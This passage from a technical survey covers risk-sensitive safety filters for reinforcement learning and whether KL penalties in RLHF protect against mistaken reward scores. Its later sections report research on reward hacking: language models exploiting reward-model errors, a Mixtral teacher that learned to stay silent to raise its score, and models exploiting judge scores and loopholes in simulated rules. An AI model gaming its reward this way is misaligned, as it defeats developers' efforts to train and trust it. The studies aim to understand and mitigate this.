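By contrast, a constraint that forbids any plan with a crash probability above 1% rules out the short route, however high its reward. The controller then needs a fallback for situations where no plan meets the constraint. To check the constraint, it also needs either a model or a certificate (a function that marks states as safe) learned from data.

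A safety filter applies a constraint to an existing controller, changing its commands only when they are unsafe. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, compare three designs:

- A predictive filter plans ahead at every step to check that the system can stay safe. It suits many kinds of system but may be too slow for real-time control.
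- Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set in advance, and a backup controller takes over at its edge. It usually works only for systems with few state variables.
- A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula or a neural network. This scales better, but someone has to design or learn the function.

Lederer and colleagues say that most such filters assume exact knowledge of the dynamics. Their method, risk-sensitive inhibitory control, uses the free energy to account for uncertainty.

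### A filter with a risk-averse limit

The designer first defines a danger cost that is high in unsafe states. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a backup policy that minimises the expected discounted total of this cost, D(s). Next, the designer finds a threshold T such that every state with D(s) at or below T is safe. During operation, the filter picks the command closest to the original controller's that satisfies

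(1/|β|) log E[exp(|β|D(s′))] ≤ T − m

Here s′ is the next state and m is a safety margin. The left-hand side is the free energy of −D(s′) with its sign reversed. By the Chernoff bound,

P(D(s′) > T) ≤ exp(−|β|m)

With β = −1 and a margin of 4.6, the probability of crossing the threshold in one step is at most 1%. Over 100 steps, a 1% risk per step guarantees only a 37% chance of staying within the threshold. To guarantee a 99% chance over 1,000 steps, the risk per step must be about 1 in 100,000, which needs a margin of 11.5.

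The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The designer knows the correct probability distributions of the noise and of the possible dynamics.
- The danger cost is at least some minimum in every unsafe state, and the threshold excludes all those states.
- In every state within the threshold, some command satisfies the limit. Lederer and colleagues prove that a suitable β and margin exist if the minimum danger cost is high enough and some policy can reduce the danger fast enough.
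- The learned D is accurate, or the margin is large enough to cover its errors.

A more negative β gives a stronger bound for the same margin but makes the limit harder to satisfy, and past a critical value no command satisfies it.

Multiplying the risks of separate steps isn't valid for a fixed unknown, such as the robot's mass. Lederer and colleagues use a different proof for this case, which assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size and that the dynamics change smoothly. It bounds the probability that the true dynamics are unsafe anywhere within the threshold, so the guarantee lasts indefinitely. This requires a larger margin because the proof has to cover the whole set with a grid of test points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. No method can guarantee safety for ever if the noise has no maximum size.

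All the tests were simulations. In one, a vehicle had to pass a round obstacle while its filter accounted for an uncertain vertical push. A filter with a uniformly tighter threshold kept the vehicle far from the obstacle on every side. The risk-averse filter, at β = −10, kept extra distance only in the vertical direction, where the push was uncertain.

The other test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an uncertain body mass and a speed limit of 2. The reward favoured running faster, so performance conflicted directly with safety. A more negative β or a larger margin reduced both violations and reward. A predictive filter that looked ten steps ahead had about as many violations as the most cautious settings, but earned less reward.

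In this experiment, both filters enforced their limits through fixed penalties so that the robot could recover after a violation. Either filter could therefore still choose a command that broke its limit, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the results.

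## Does the KL penalty make language models cautious?

Developers of language models use the same kind of KL penalty on the policy that kept the delivery robot close to a human driver's habits. They add it when training a model to produce high-scoring answers, hoping to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the scores. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not make the model averse to risk, because the value the model is trained to maximise is a free energy with a positive β.

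### The penalised objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for the KL penalty, which is that a language model trained only to maximise the score may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference is often the same language model before this stage of training.

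For a given prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, let r(y) be the answer's score, and let λ be the weight on the penalty. The objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/ρ(y)]

This is the soft-control objective again, with λ in place of 1/η, so the optimum is the tilted distribution

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z = E_ρ[exp(r/λ)]

The best achievable value is λ log Z, the free energy of the reference model's scores at β = 1/λ. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. (Papers on language models often write the penalty weight as β, so a large β there means a risk parameter close to zero.)

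At the optimum, r(y) − λ log[π*(y)/ρ(y)] equals λ log Z for every answer. Averaging this equation over π* and then over ρ, and subtracting, gives the exact gain in average score:

λ[KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π*)]

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved this result and used it to measure how close real training methods come to the limit. On a safety task and a summarisation task, two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the limit, while generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one came close.

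A language model chooses its own words, so a positive β does not make it optimistic about chance outcomes, but the objective still treats every score as accurate.

### A mistaken score

Suppose the reference model gives an answer that scores 10 one time in a hundred, and otherwise gives answers that score 0. With λ = 2, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the high-scoring answer by e⁵, or about 148, and gives that answer about 60% of the time. The free energy is 1.81, although the reference model's mean score is only 0.1. A risk-averse free energy with β = −0.5 would be 0.02.

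If the score of 10 is a mistake and the answer is worthless, the penalty has limited the damage, because without it the model would give that answer every time. But the model still gives it 60 times as often as it did before training. Raising λ to 5 would reduce the share to 7%, and would equally reduce the share of an answer that was correctly scored 10.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, makes this point by comparing two outputs that are equally likely under the reference. Their relative frequency after training depends only on their scores. At λ = 2, a bad answer mistakenly scored 10 would appear 2.7 times as often as a good answer correctly scored 8.

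To make the model cautious, the designer has to include uncertainty about the score. Suppose the score of 10 is correct with probability 0.9, and otherwise the answer does harm worth −20. The mean is 7, and a model trained on the mean would give the answer 25% of the time. The free energy at β = −0.1 is about −0.7, and a model trained on the free energy would give the answer 0.7% of the time, less often than the reference model does.

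*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing the best of N sampled answers. It lowers the estimated reward of answers that are atypical for the language model, because the reward model is more likely to be wrong about those.

### Choosing the attitude to risk

Some researchers change the attitude to risk on purpose. In mathematical training, a program usually scores an answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* replaces the average reward with a free energy at a positive β. Its algorithm, RS-GRPO, gives each answer the weight

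(1/β)[exp(βr)/mean(exp(βr)) − 1]

Setting β to 2 concentrates training on hard questions. If only one of sixteen answers to a question is correct, the weight on that answer rises from 0.94 to 2.14. If fifteen are correct, the weight on the wrong one shrinks from −0.94 to −0.43.

The purpose is to stop a model from settling on the first approach that works. In a test with 100 possible actions, the policy started near an action worth 0.6, and the best action was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with β of 4 or more found the best action. Very large values of β slowed training down.

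The researchers then trained five language models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average results for three of the models, as the percentage of questions solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
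| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Most of the gain is in the 32-attempt score, as expected from an objective that rewards occasional success. Another method that directly targets repeated attempts scored higher on this measure for the 7B model, at 51.0, but lower on single attempts. With hundreds of attempts per question, two of the five models solved no more questions after RS-GRPO than before any training.

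Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that training should be risk-averse. They group questions into bundles of five and, instead of using the free energy, give extra weight to the lowest-scoring fifth of bundles and ignore the highest-scoring fifth. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.7% on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and 40.4% for GRPO itself. Some of these benchmarks are small, and the lead over DAPO on AIME 2024 is two questions out of 30. When Ren and colleagues reversed the weights to favour high-scoring bundles, the model's answers quickly lost variety and its progress stalled.

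The two results are compatible, because "risk" refers to a different distribution in each. RS-GRPO is risk-seeking about the answers to a single question. If the model solves that question with probability p, the free energy is (1/β) log[1 + p(e^β − 1)], which rises fastest with p when p is small. RiskPO is risk-averse across questions, where the low scores come from the hard ones. Both methods therefore shift training towards questions that the model usually gets wrong.

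Risk-seeking in the ordinary sense is useful when only the best attempt matters. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on one research problem at a time, using the free energy with a positive β. Their best version of one graphics-chip program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. They found no constant β that worked well across tasks, so for each group of attempts their algorithm picks the β whose tilted distribution has a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights, as *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains. EVaR also uses a fixed KL budget to select β, but on the risk-averse side.

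### Making the worst answers better

Developers worried about rare harmful answers have mostly used CVaR instead of the free energy. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) maximise the CVaR of the score minus the KL penalty. They train a single model that takes the CVaR level as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining it.

The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model. On a task that scores answers for harmlessness, the average score of the worst 20% of answers rose from −2.83 to 8.54 after training. Separate models trained for each risk level reached 8.58, so using one model for all levels gave only a slightly lower score. Describing the risk level in the prompt of the untrained model gave only 0.98.

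Caution lowered scores on one task but not on another. For harmlessness, a model trained on the worst 10% of answers scored higher than one trained on the worst 90%, at 9.14 against 8.74, even when the test covered the worst 80%. For writing positive film reviews, the more cautious model scored lower on the same test, at 0.79 against 0.89. The comparison has no model trained on the average over all answers, so it does not show the full effect of risk aversion.

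*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) controls a broader family of tail measures, which also excludes the free energy. Its models gave less harmful answers than models trained with a limit on average harm, and they were about as helpful.

These methods guard against low scores but not against mistaken ones. A model that always gave the answer with the mistaken 10 would have a CVaR of 10 at every level, before the KL penalty is applied. Liu and colleagues partly checked for this problem by using a separate language model to judge safety, and it ranked the methods similarly.

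How a model itself chooses between gambles is a separate question. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave several models a questionnaire that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, all scored close to average. Other prompts could shift the scores a lot, but further training on example choices changed the models' preferences more reliably.

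### What the penalty does protect against

The best argument for the KL penalty is that it can preserve prohibitions. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference does too. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability the policy has moved. Under that limit, the policy can move probability onto the highest-scoring action even if the reference never takes it.

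For answers that are merely rare, the protection depends on how much KL divergence is allowed. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain takes a divergence of 13.8, but a divergence of 1 is enough to raise its probability to about 9.5%.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify conditions under which the penalty works well. They write the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality, and very large values of each are exponentially rare, weakening the penalty raises true quality, without limit if quality has no upper limit.

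The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1, so that the mean is 1.5. A policy that raised the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 could have a mean score of 16.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. With a Gaussian score, the same divergence could raise the mean by at most 0.024 standard deviations. If the enormous scores are all errors, the answers are no better than before. The free energy is also infinite for every λ, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

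Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so large a divergence. Their search could not cover every possible sequence, but heavy tails do not seem to explain why current reward models fail.

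They suggest that the independence assumption fails instead, because answers with large errors also tend to be bad. The mistaken 10 is an example. Its error is bounded, but it falls on a worthless answer, which the optimal policy still gives 60% of the time.

### A reference that only imitates

Cohen and colleagues point out a different weakness. Developers usually want the model to stay close to what trustworthy people would do, but the reference model only predicts their behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor gives some probability to actions those people would never take, because its training data don't rule them out. The trained model can then take those actions for a finite KL penalty.

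The reference language model gives some probability to outputs that should not occur. A robot's model has the opposite problem when it gives zero probability to a crash that can happen.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised predictor, the KL penalty for switching to a high-reward policy after an unprecedented event has an upper limit. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data only makes the remaining unprecedented events more complex, and does so extremely slowly.

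In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played a teacher talking with a student. The reward measured how positive the student's replies were, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. It learned to say nothing, which led the student to reply with nothing. Switching to silence used most of the budget, and staying silent afterwards used almost none.

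Another language model judged the original teacher better than the trained one in 85% of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger. At the same total budget, the share of silent turns was at least as high in longer conversations, so a low average penalty per word is not reassuring.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. If one plausible model gives an action zero probability, so does the reference. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference for a large language model, and the requests for help could be a burden.

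### Results from 2026

Recent experiments support the view that the penalty does little to protect against a wrong score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from another language model, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the trained models exploited the scores to a similar extent at every weight. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested models in simulated rule systems with loopholes, and a KL penalty changed their behaviour only slightly.

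These results concern the weights that developers might use, since a large enough weight would prevent exploitation by preventing almost all change to the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show theoretically that the loss from a wrong score grows as the error gets larger and as λ gets smaller. They also prove that averaging several reward models reduces the loss under mild assumptions, although averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the models share.

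Other methods are designed to keep the score accurate during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty in RLHF and on mathematics tasks.

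In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for specific mistakes instead. During training, a language model reads sampled answers and writes penalties for bad habits the reward model seems to favour. In clinical counselling and creative writing, scores from the reward model kept rising when it was used alone, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the final results were better.
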